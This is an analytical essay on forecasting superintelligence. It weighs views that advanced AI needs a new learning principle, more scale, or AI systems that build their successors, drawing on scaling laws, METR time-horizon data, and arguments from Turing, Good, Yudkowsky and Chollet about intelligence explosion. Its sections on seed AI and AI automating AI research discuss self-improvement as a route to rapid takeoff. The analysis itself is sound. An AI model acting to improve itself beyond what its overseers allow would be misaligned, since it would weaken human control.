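The forum post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* makes a bolder prediction. Its author suspects that a handful of scientific papers, comparable in length and complexity to Einstein's of 1905, could describe the core human learning algorithm. The author admits this is gut instinct, and predicts that if it is wrong, nobody will build a superintelligence by 2121. But a complicated human algorithm would not justify such a late date. As a commenter points out, evolution might have stumbled on something very complicated, and engineers could still make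 something simpler that works.

### Why the date is hard to predict

A compact principle would remove much of the design work in Tomasik's argument, but people would still have to find it. Byrnes compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have failed to prove since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. The proof may be long and intricate, or it may look elegant once found. Even if forecasters knew that it would fit on ten pages, they still wouldn't know when someone would find it.

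Progress is also harder to measure on this view than on Hanson's. A forecaster can track how quickly engineers finish thousands of parts, but can't track progress toward a single missing insight in the same way. Better language models might help researchers find it, but the models' test scores don't measure how close anyone is to a different learning method.

Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or roughly 2030 to 2050 counting from 2025, and adds that nobody really knows. He answers people who think this is too soon by pointing out that only five years separated the first large language models in 2018 from GPT-4 in 2023. For those who expect it sooner, he replies that hard problems can go unsolved for decades, and that his impression of current research is that a breakthrough within five years is unlikely.

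A commenter objects that if language models stall, there is no strong reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's core algorithm without success. Another person in the thread replies that experiments have become cheap. A training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030, so many more researchers could test unusual ideas at a realistic scale. Even so, the person who replied puts the chance of human-level AI within a decade at only about 20% if current progress stalls.

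The order of events is uncertain too. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may arrive before anyone has deployed the new method, in a world that still looks much like today's. Transformative AI and full superintelligence would then come at almost the same time. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big computing cluster more than a year before a gaming graphics card could train a superintelligence. That would give people some warning even if the underlying idea came as a surprise.

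## The view that today's simple learning methods are enough at larger scale

Proponents of scaling think researchers already have most of the learning method that advanced AI requires, so they see little need for a new principle. They expect the remaining detail to come from data and computing power.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have worked best in the end, by a large margin. He says this is because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But within a few years far more computing power becomes available,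 and the programs that can use it overtake the others.

Chess is one of Sutton's examples. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through vast numbers of positions, while many researchers had been trying to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. In *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak adds that researchers keep resisting the pattern because they enjoy getting results from their own understanding of a problem, and find it much less satisfying to discover a method that makes better use of a large computer.

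Sutton's second lesson, which yixionghao quotes in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Tomasik holds a similar view, but Sutton concludes that people should stop trying to build the contents in, because there is no end to them, and should build only methods that can find and capture the complexity themselves.

Human design contributed more to these successes than Sutton's essay suggests. Deep Blue's makers spent years tuning its rules for judging positions, with a grandmaster's help, and the networks that won in computer vision had a structure that people had designed for images. Sutton also picks cases in which general methods won and leaves out those that failed despite having plenty of computing power. His advice is about what kind of method to look for, so someone could follow it and still believe that nobody has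 found the right one.

Sutton seems to believe this himself. In 2025 he said that language models are not what his lesson recommends. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton that year, paraphrased the objection in *We are near the end of the exponential*, his February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Patel wasn't sure Sutton would accept his paraphrase, which was that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, or specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser.

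### Scaling laws

The scaling hypothesis is more specific than the bitter lesson because it concerns a particular method, neural networks. Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks keep absorbing data and computing power, and that they generalise better and develop new abilities as the problems get harder. His main evidence was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 and which was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Many people, including Gwern, had expected the gains from size to shrink or even reverse, but this did not happen.

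Researchers had by then found a regular relationship between the size of a training run and its result. Kaplan and colleagues established it for language models in 2020, according to iohanngrig, in *The scaling hypothesis*. A simple version of such a scaling law is:

L = E + k / C^a

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is the amount of computation used in training. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants k and a come from experiments. If a is 0.05, for example, ten times more computation reduces the avoidable part of the loss by about 11%, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the avoidable part takes 2^20, or about a million, times more computation.

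A developer can use a scaling law to predict how much a larger training run will reduce the model's loss before paying for it. But each improvement takes far more compute than the one before. The law also predicts only the loss, and developers can't work out from it how low the loss must be before a model can run a company.

Researchers disagree about why the curve is so regular. Beren (2025) argues in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* that the regularity comes more from the data than from the learner. A network first learns the patterns that account for most of the variation in its data, such as common words, and rarer ones later. The shape of the curve then depends on how quickly the patterns become rare. Mathematicians can prove something like this for very simple, linear networks, and Beren hypothesizes that ordinary networks learn in nearly the same way. If so, a cleverer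 architecture might change the curve less than hoped, which would support the idea that the remaining complexity is in the data.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did as much as anyone to promote scaling, said in 2025 that the field was returning to research and that new ideas mattered more again. Amodei disagreed a few months later, telling Patel that larger runs of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, were still producing gains.

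### Amodei's big blob of compute

In 2017 Amodei wrote his own version of the hypothesis, called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he says he still holds it. He thinks clever techniques matter little and only seven things matter much. The first four are the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that a system can keep pursuing at any scale, such as predicting text or winning rewards. The last two concern numerical stability, which keeps a large training run from breaking down.

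He thinks reinforcement learning now scales the way pre-training did. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. If ten times more training raises a score from 50% to 60%, the next tenfold increase should raise it to about 70%. Patel points out that no company has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for pre-training.

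Patel also presses him on the practice environments that some companies specialise in building, which teach models to use one piece of office software after another. Amodei answers that the aim is to get models to generalise, not to cover every skill. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to produce similar generalisation as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

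If he is right that practice at a few hundred tasks produces skill at thousands, little design work remains. But engineers will have to build environments for one occupation after another if practice at one task improves mainly that task. Progress will then look much as Hanson expects, with environments in place of modules.

Amodei concedes that it is a puzzle why models need to read trillions of words when people learn from far fewer. He suggests that training does part of what evolution did for people, since a network starts with random weights while a brain starts with a lot of useful wiring. He guesses that the difference won't matter. This may be true for timelines, because an inefficient method can still succeed if somebody pays for it.

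In 2025 Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, listed several abilities that AI agents still lacked, including continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn on the job. Amodei responds to such worries by saying that a trained model learns well from the text it is given, which can run to about a million words. That may be enough for a project lasting a few weeks. But an employee builds up knowledge of a company over years, and a model loses what it learned from the text once the text is gone, unless the software around it saves that knowledge.

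His remaining doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He is almost sure that skill at tasks a program can check will carry over to these, and says this is already happening.

### METR's time horizons

The trend that people most often cite for this view comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the task length, h is the horizon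 and b sets how steeply success falls:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

With h at four hours and b at 1, the model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour.

METR's time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people widely share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR warns against this reading. Its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score. The models did much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

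The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although the models themselves had not changed, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The new task set had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time lies near or beyond the end of the data. A few lucky or unlucky results can then move the estimate by many hours.

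METR responded by adding much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new edition on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

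The new edition also includes tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* the blogger thezvi similarly complained that it struggles to work out what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems. These results suggest that skill at judgement doesn't follow automatically from skill at checkable tasks. They don't refute Amodei, since skill at judgement may still be improving, but more slowly.

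Figures from inside the companies are lower still. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real research work and finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. (Naam raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.) The benchmark trend would predict tasks 41 times longer at Google and 33 times longer at OpenAI. METR's use of people new to the project could explain perhaps a tenfold gap, but not all of this one.

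Extrapolation can also underestimate progress. Researchers measured how well models answer without writing out their reasoning, and predicted from data up to April 2026 that the 50% time horizon might pass seven minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though they can't be precise because it scored so close to the top of their test.

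### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. GPT-4 scored about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, three and a half years later, scored 167. Naam notes that about five points have corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, the 41-point difference amounts to just over eight doublings, or tasks roughly 300 times longer.

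But nobody knows whether five points at the top of the scale represent as much extra ability as five points at the bottom. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like those on a thermometer. If three models score 120, 130 and 140, we can be confident that each is better than the last, but not that the two steps are equal. A straight line on the chart may therefore come from the way the index is built. Time horizons have a natural unit, but the same doubt applies, because moving from one-week to two-week tasks might be much easier or much harder than moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

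### What a smooth curve can hide

Steady growth, even on a perfect measure, would not show that the recipe is simple. Sutton's argument starts from the smoothly falling cost of computing, but chipmakers sustained that decline for decades only by inventing new transistors and new ways to print circuits. AI progress could also depend on many inventions. If a laboratory finds twenty changes a year that each make training 4% more efficient, together they make it 2.2 times as efficient (1.04^20). A chart with one point for each new model would show steady growth but not the twenty changes behind it.

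One example is the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, which *METR Time Horizons* links to the expansion of reinforcement learning. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Somebody had to discover how to make reinforcement learning improve language models. Amodei can say that his list already included objectives based on rewards, but a list that general would fit almost any method that worked.

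METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published the report on 5 November. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but calls that number very uncertain.

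If METR is right, research effort matters a great deal even when computing power grows at its usual rate. This counts against the view that only scale matters, but it is compatible with a weaker view that the basic learning method already exists and the remaining improvements are small and can be found with AI's help.

The evidence allows other readings. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when the larger Mythos models appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times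 steeper also fits well.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by its findings, agrees that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

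### Dates set by money, chips, power and data

If today's learning methods are enough, the date of advanced AI depends mainly on how quickly companies can obtain computing power and data. Suppose the next important level of ability takes a thousand times more computation than today's largest training runs. The wait is five years if the computation in the largest run quadruples every year, and ten if it doubles.

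That rate depends first on money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. More revenue pays for more computation, which should lead to better models and more revenue. Amodei notes that such growth can't last because the world economy is only so large. He also buys less computing power than his forecasts might seem to justify, because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). If customers came a year later than he expected, Anthropic would still have to pay for the data centres. Uncertainty about timing therefore slows spending that would speed up progress.

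Money also can't buy everything at once, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Amodei gives a 90% chance that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, but says it could be delayed by events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories there. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

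Data may be the hardest of these limits to forecast. Companies can generate practice problems in mathematics and programming almost without limit, but to train judgement they need expert assessors or real outcomes, and outcomes can take years to arrive. If skill carries over from checkable tasks to judgement, as Amodei expects, the shortage of such data matters little, and full superintelligence might follow transformative AI as fast as companies can add computing power. If skill carries over poorly, full superintelligence may have to wait for data that companies can't get quickly even by spending more.

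## The view that a simple starting system can build the complex one

Even if today's learning methods are good enough, somebody still has to collect data, build practice environments and find ways to make training more efficient. People have done most of this work so far, but AI systems could take over more and more of it. A superintelligence might then be extremely complex even though people designed only a fairly simple predecessor.

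### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. He guessed that a machine could hold a convincing written conversation with about a billion binary digits of storage, half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years, assuming they discarded none of their work.

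Alan Turing thought it would be quicker to program a child's mind and then educate it than to program an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so it would be fairly easy to program. He expected teaching it to take about as much work as teaching a human child. Education would change the machine's lesser rules but not its basic rules of learning, much as a country can pass new laws under an old constitution.

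Turing didn't expect to get the child machine right on the first attempt. Experimenters would teach one version, see how well it learned and then try another, taking the place of natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because experimenters could trace a weakness to its cause and choose a change likely to fix it.

The machine's teachers would also need a fast way to pass on information. Turing points out that if they could only reward and punish, the machine would receive at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment, so a text containing 10,000 bits would take at least 10,000 of them. He therefore wanted to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language as well. Language models avoid this limit during pre-training, when every word of text provides a correction. Reinforcement learning gives them far less information, sometimes a single score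 for hours of work.

Language models are good evidence for Turing's idea of combining a short program with a long education. Nanochat's code contains about 2.6 million bits, excluding the library it depends on, so one person working at Turing's speed could have written it in seven years. But Turing underestimated how much education such a program would need. Education is also a better explanation of how a machine could catch up with people than of how it could go far beyond its teachers.

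### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

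People would still have to design the first such machine before machines could design later ones. Good expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, which would learn the meanings of words largely on its own if its designers chose the right parameters and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. People would then teach it much as they teach a child. The designers would need repeated rounds of speculation, theory and experiment to find the parameters, and even the general approach to the design.

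By this report's definition, Good's first ultraintelligent machine is already a full superintelligence.

The explosion therefore begins too late to save people any of the earlier design work. For the first superintelligence to arrive sooner, AI systems would have to become good at designing AI while still worse than people at other things.

Good thought the last step would be short. He considered it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gives no detailed argument for this figure, which would be far too low if greater intelligence required a lot of new design as well as more hardware. His definition also doesn't imply that the explosion would be large. If one machine designed a successor that was 10% better, and each later improvement was half the size of the one before, even an endless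 series of successors would end up only about 21% better than the original.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky wanted machines to help design AI earlier. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he says he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. He accepts Chollet's summary of the idea as more or less what he meant, in which a system slightly better than people at general problem-solving designs better AI systems, and these design even better ones.

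In Yudkowsky's early accounts, human designers do more than the word "seed" suggests. Programmers would first have to build a complete system with at least weak general intelligence. It would start by improving small parts of itself for which the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success, such as the speed of a piece of code. Later it might invent useful algorithms and fit them into the whole. The programmers would make nearly all the early progress, and Yudkowsky warned that self-improvement was not an easy way to get intelligence from an unintelligent core. Like Turing's child, the system would learn from experience, but it could also change how it learned.

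Yudkowsky pictured an AI that could understand and edit its own program. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large neural network the way a programmer reads code, so today's systems are more likely to improve AI by working on their successors. They can write training code, select data and run experiments, but each successor then needs training, which can take months. By 2017 Yudkowsky regarded self-improvement as only part of a wider question about how ability grows with more resources and better design. He noted that Go programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves.

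### Tuning a system as it grows

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik uses animal development to question whether engineers could make enough measurements to tune a seed AI's settings in a short time. He points out that our DNA accumulated over billions of years through vast numbers of evolutionary "experiments". But he also notes that most people mature successfully despite a few mutations and very different upbringings, so human development must tolerate some error.

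The chance of finding a working seed AI depends heavily on how much error its design tolerates. Suppose a seed AI has ten settings. If half the possible values of each setting would work, an engineer who chose them all at random would succeed about once in a thousand tries. If only one value in a hundred would work, the chance would be one in 10^20. We can't tell from human development which case is closer to the truth for AI, because a mutation that somebody survives is usually a small change to a design that already works, and so is little evidence of how hard the design was to find.

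Turing's point about experimenters is a better reply, since engineers don't have to choose at random. For example, if a network's error swings up and down during training, they can suspect that its weights are changing too much at each step and lower the learning rate. This works less well for faults that appear only in very large systems, where each test is expensive.

Tomasik also thinks that settings that worked early in development would probably fail later, so designers would have to develop the AI in small steps, with a lot of tuning at each one. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, is evidence against this in at least one field, because it went from beginner to champion without a redesign. It started without any human games and learned by playing against itself. According to MIRI, it was far better than any person within three days, and its architecture was much simpler than that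 of the original AlphaGo.

Tomasik attributes the original AlphaGo's success mainly to the limited complexity of Go, and the same reply applies here. Go's rules never change and every game has a clear result, whereas someone learning to run a company keeps meeting new kinds of problems. Language models are mixed evidence. Karpathy's single dial suggests that one design can work over a wide range of sizes, but to get much of the recent improvement, developers had to add reinforcement learning, a new stage of development that needed new design.

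People wouldn't necessarily have to do the later tuning, since a seed AI is meant to take it over. Tomasik doubts that this would make progress faster. He argues that it is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something equally intelligent. He compares AI to a company that is catching up with the market leader and can copy what already works. Once AI has caught up with people, he argues, it will have no superior example to follow.

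This is a good reason to expect some kinds of progress to become harder. But designers can build a system that is better than they are at a task without having a better player to copy, as Deep Blue's designers did in chess. An AI system could also compensate for harder problems by working much faster than people or by running as many copies, as Tomasik concedes.

His remaining worry is that automatic tuning would take enormous computing power, as it did in evolution. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent designer can find designs evolution can't. Natural selection never gave animals steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, but engineers build skyscrapers and cars.

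Suppose an improvement requires three changes, each useless without the other two, and each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a random trial. All three will appear together about once in a billion trials. A designer who understands why they belong together can make them all at once. How much computation this saves depends on how well the designer understands AI. When no designer, human or AI, understands why a method works, they have to use trial and error, and each trial may be a long training run.

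### Bottlenecks

Chollet's argument in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) would apply even to an AI that could tune itself perfectly. He says that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He thinks no single person could build an AI more intelligent than a human, because that takes a civilisation with its books, computers and mathematics. He expects the same to be true of any single AI.

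Chollet expects the parts of a brain that don't improve to become bottlenecks, and the smarter parts to become harder to coordinate. His main example is science, where better tools have not produced faster progress. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous half-century, and researchers now need longer training and work in narrower fields.

Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy kept growing and didn't run out of wheat in the year 1200. He adds that if coordination problems limited intelligence so tightly, they should also have prevented people from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. He blames the bottlenecks in science on human institutions and brains. Every new researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, while an AI system could copy what another already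 knew.

Yudkowsky also doubts that it takes a civilisation to outdo one. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds often combine inefficiently, presumably because speech is so slow. A chess game may exaggerate this inefficiency, since a group can't divide up the choice of a move as easily as a research programme.

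The example of the economy also doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's argument. It shows that growth can continue despite bottlenecks, but it isn't evidence that growth can be sudden, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Tomasik similarly argues that the economy and computer chips have both improved with the help of their own earlier products without explosive progress. He quotes Hanson's observation that computers made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because the design problems got harder too.

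Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks would waste a lot of extra speed. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster, and that computers a thousand times faster would speed up research by a factor of five at most. If everything else continued at its old pace, these guesses imply that about 2% of the work doesn't depend on the speed of researchers' brains and at least 20% doesn't depend on the speed of computers. Chollet would put the first figure far higher, since he writes that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of AI research consists of thinking rather than waiting for something else.

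The slow part could be physical equipment. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper sceptical of an intelligence explosion says that AI may hit a bottleneck if any essential component can't improve quickly. It gives the example of computer chips, where fitting in more transistors keeps getting more expensive and difficult. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that data could be another slow part, which fits the earlier worry about abilities that no program can score.

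Training time may matter as much as either. If each generation of AI takes three months to train, there can be only four generations a year, however fast the systems work between training runs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that helps to develop AI, concludes that the most extreme kind of growth, in which progress heads towards infinity at a fixed date, is impossible unless the time needed for each cycle of development rapidly approaches zero. Developers could shorten the cycle by improving the software around an existing model, or by training the model further instead of starting again, though each step might achieve less.

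### How much AI research AI systems can do

By 2026 researchers could test part of this view directly by giving AI systems real research to do. The usual tests are poorly suited for this. Some use narrow tasks that a program can check, which leaves out open-ended research. Others submit AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, who are overworked and often disagree.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors graded the results.

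The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail, and six days is much less time than people usually spend on a paper. The graders also knew whose work they were judging and had already chosen an approach of their own, which might have made them harder to satisfy. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the result fits METR's experience with models that tried to design tests of AI systems. In both cases the models could do a lot of work but had trouble deciding what work was worth doing.

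AI systems can speed up research a good deal without overcoming this weakness. Taken at face value, METR's very uncertain estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic implies that progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. AI could have produced this speed-up without contributing any new research ideas if engineering had taken up 42% of research time and AI had cut that to almost nothing.

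Agents can also improve a learning program. The agent that tested changes to nanochat cut the program's training time by about 18%, but this is a long way from a seed AI. A faster nanochat produces the same modest chatbot sooner, and that chatbot cannot improve nanochat. The agent depends on a much larger model, which the changes do not improve. For the gains to compound, the changes would also have to work in training the agent's own successor.

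### Engineering and new insights

AI systems can increase the supply of insights before they have ideas of their own, by doing the engineering needed to test more of people's ideas. Suppose one idea in a hundred works and a laboratory can test 50 a year, so it makes one discovery every two years on average. If AI agents allowed it to test 500 equally promising ideas a year, it would average five discoveries a year, even if people still thought of every idea.

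This assumes that researchers have many good untested ideas and enough computing power to test them. If nobody has thought of the important idea, running more experiments on familiar ones may help very little. Full-scale tests would also remain scarce, because each can occupy a large part of a company's computers.

Agents that are good at engineering would therefore help most if Hanson is right that AI needs thousands of parts. Much of the work would be building and tuning components whose purpose people already understood, which is close to what agents can do now. They would help less if Byrnes is right that AI needs a different learning method. Agents could easily test candidate methods, but somebody would first have to propose the right one.

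Agents that build practice environments, connect software and adapt existing models to new jobs might be enough to transform the economy. Full superintelligence also requires excellent judgement about which research questions to pursue. If that judgement depends on an insight that current agents can't supply, automating this engineering might bring transformative AI forward by more than it brings forward superintelligence.

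Tomasik expects machines to take over AI research gradually. He suggests a scale on which human intelligence is 1 and an AI that can build smarter AI is 2. Ordinary software tools take people to 1.1, 1.2 and so on, with no single moment when the process changes in kind. The agents of 2026, which do the engineering while people choose the questions, fit this picture fairly well. They also complicate forecasting, because recent progress already includes some of their help. A forecaster who extends the recent trend and then adds a separate speed-up for AI's contribution to research may count part of that contribution twice.

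## What mathematics proves about simple and powerful predictors

Whether a short program can be a powerful learner is partly a mathematical question. Mathematicians usually study it through prediction, because an agent that can predict the results of its actions can choose the best action. The standard problem is to guess the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. This includes predicting text, images and sound, since computers store them as zeros and ones too.

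### Ideal prediction and ideal action

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, defines ideal prediction. It takes every program that could have produced the digits seen so far and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so short programs count for more. Suppose only two programs fit the digits 010101. One is 20 bits long and continues the alternation, so its next digit is 0. The other is 30 bits long and switches to printing ones. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is about 99.9%.

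In general, let M(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then:

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Here x1 means the digits x followed by a 1, and x0 means x followed by a 0.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a limit on how much worse this method can do than a rival predictor. Loss is measured in bits. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the correct digit a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it a quarter. If the method gives a rival predictor a weight of 2^−L, the method's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most L bits, however long the sequence is. For L = 1,000, the excess over a million predictions averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

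No computer can carry out the method, though. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer could produce approximations that converge on the right probability, but it couldn't tell how close the current one was.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined ideal action in a similar way, with an agent called AIXI. For each possible course of action, AIXI would work out the total future reward under every program that fits its experience so far. It would average these rewards, again giving shorter programs more weight, and choose the action with the highest average. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent.

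AIXI is uncomputable too, but Hutter describes a version that a computer could run in principle. It outperforms every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most time t, but it needs time on the order of t × 2^l. Even if l is only 1,000 bits, the length of a two-line email, 2^l is about 10^301.

AIXI's equation fits on one line. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) uses this to argue that ideal intelligence may have a simple description from which most of its familiar traits emerge. That is some encouragement for people who believe in a compact core, but perfect chess also has a short definition: choose the move with the best result if both sides play perfectly from then on. Programmers have had that definition since computer chess began, but needed decades to write a program that could beat the world champion, because no computer can examine every possible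 game.

### Every predictor has an opposing sequence

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, investigated whether a predictor that computers can run could be as short and general as Solomonoff's. He defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of digits and, after a finite time, guesses the next one. It can "learn to predict" a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if nobody knows when it has reached that point. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so any limit he proves holds however much hardware or data it has.

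His first important result is that every predictor fails completely on some sequence. Each digit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier digits. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) is at most slightly greater than the predictor's.

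One simple predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit it saw. The opposing sequence starts with 1, to differ from the first guess. The predictor then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. It guesses 0 next, so the third digit is 1. The result is 101010..., a very simple sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every digit.

An engineer could fix this by adding a second rule, which guesses 1 first and then the opposite of the previous digit. The improved predictor follows whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far, and uses the original rule when they are tied. It makes one mistake on 101010... and then gets everything right. But it has its own opposing sequence, 11001100..., on which each rule is right half the time and the predictor follows the wrong one at every step.

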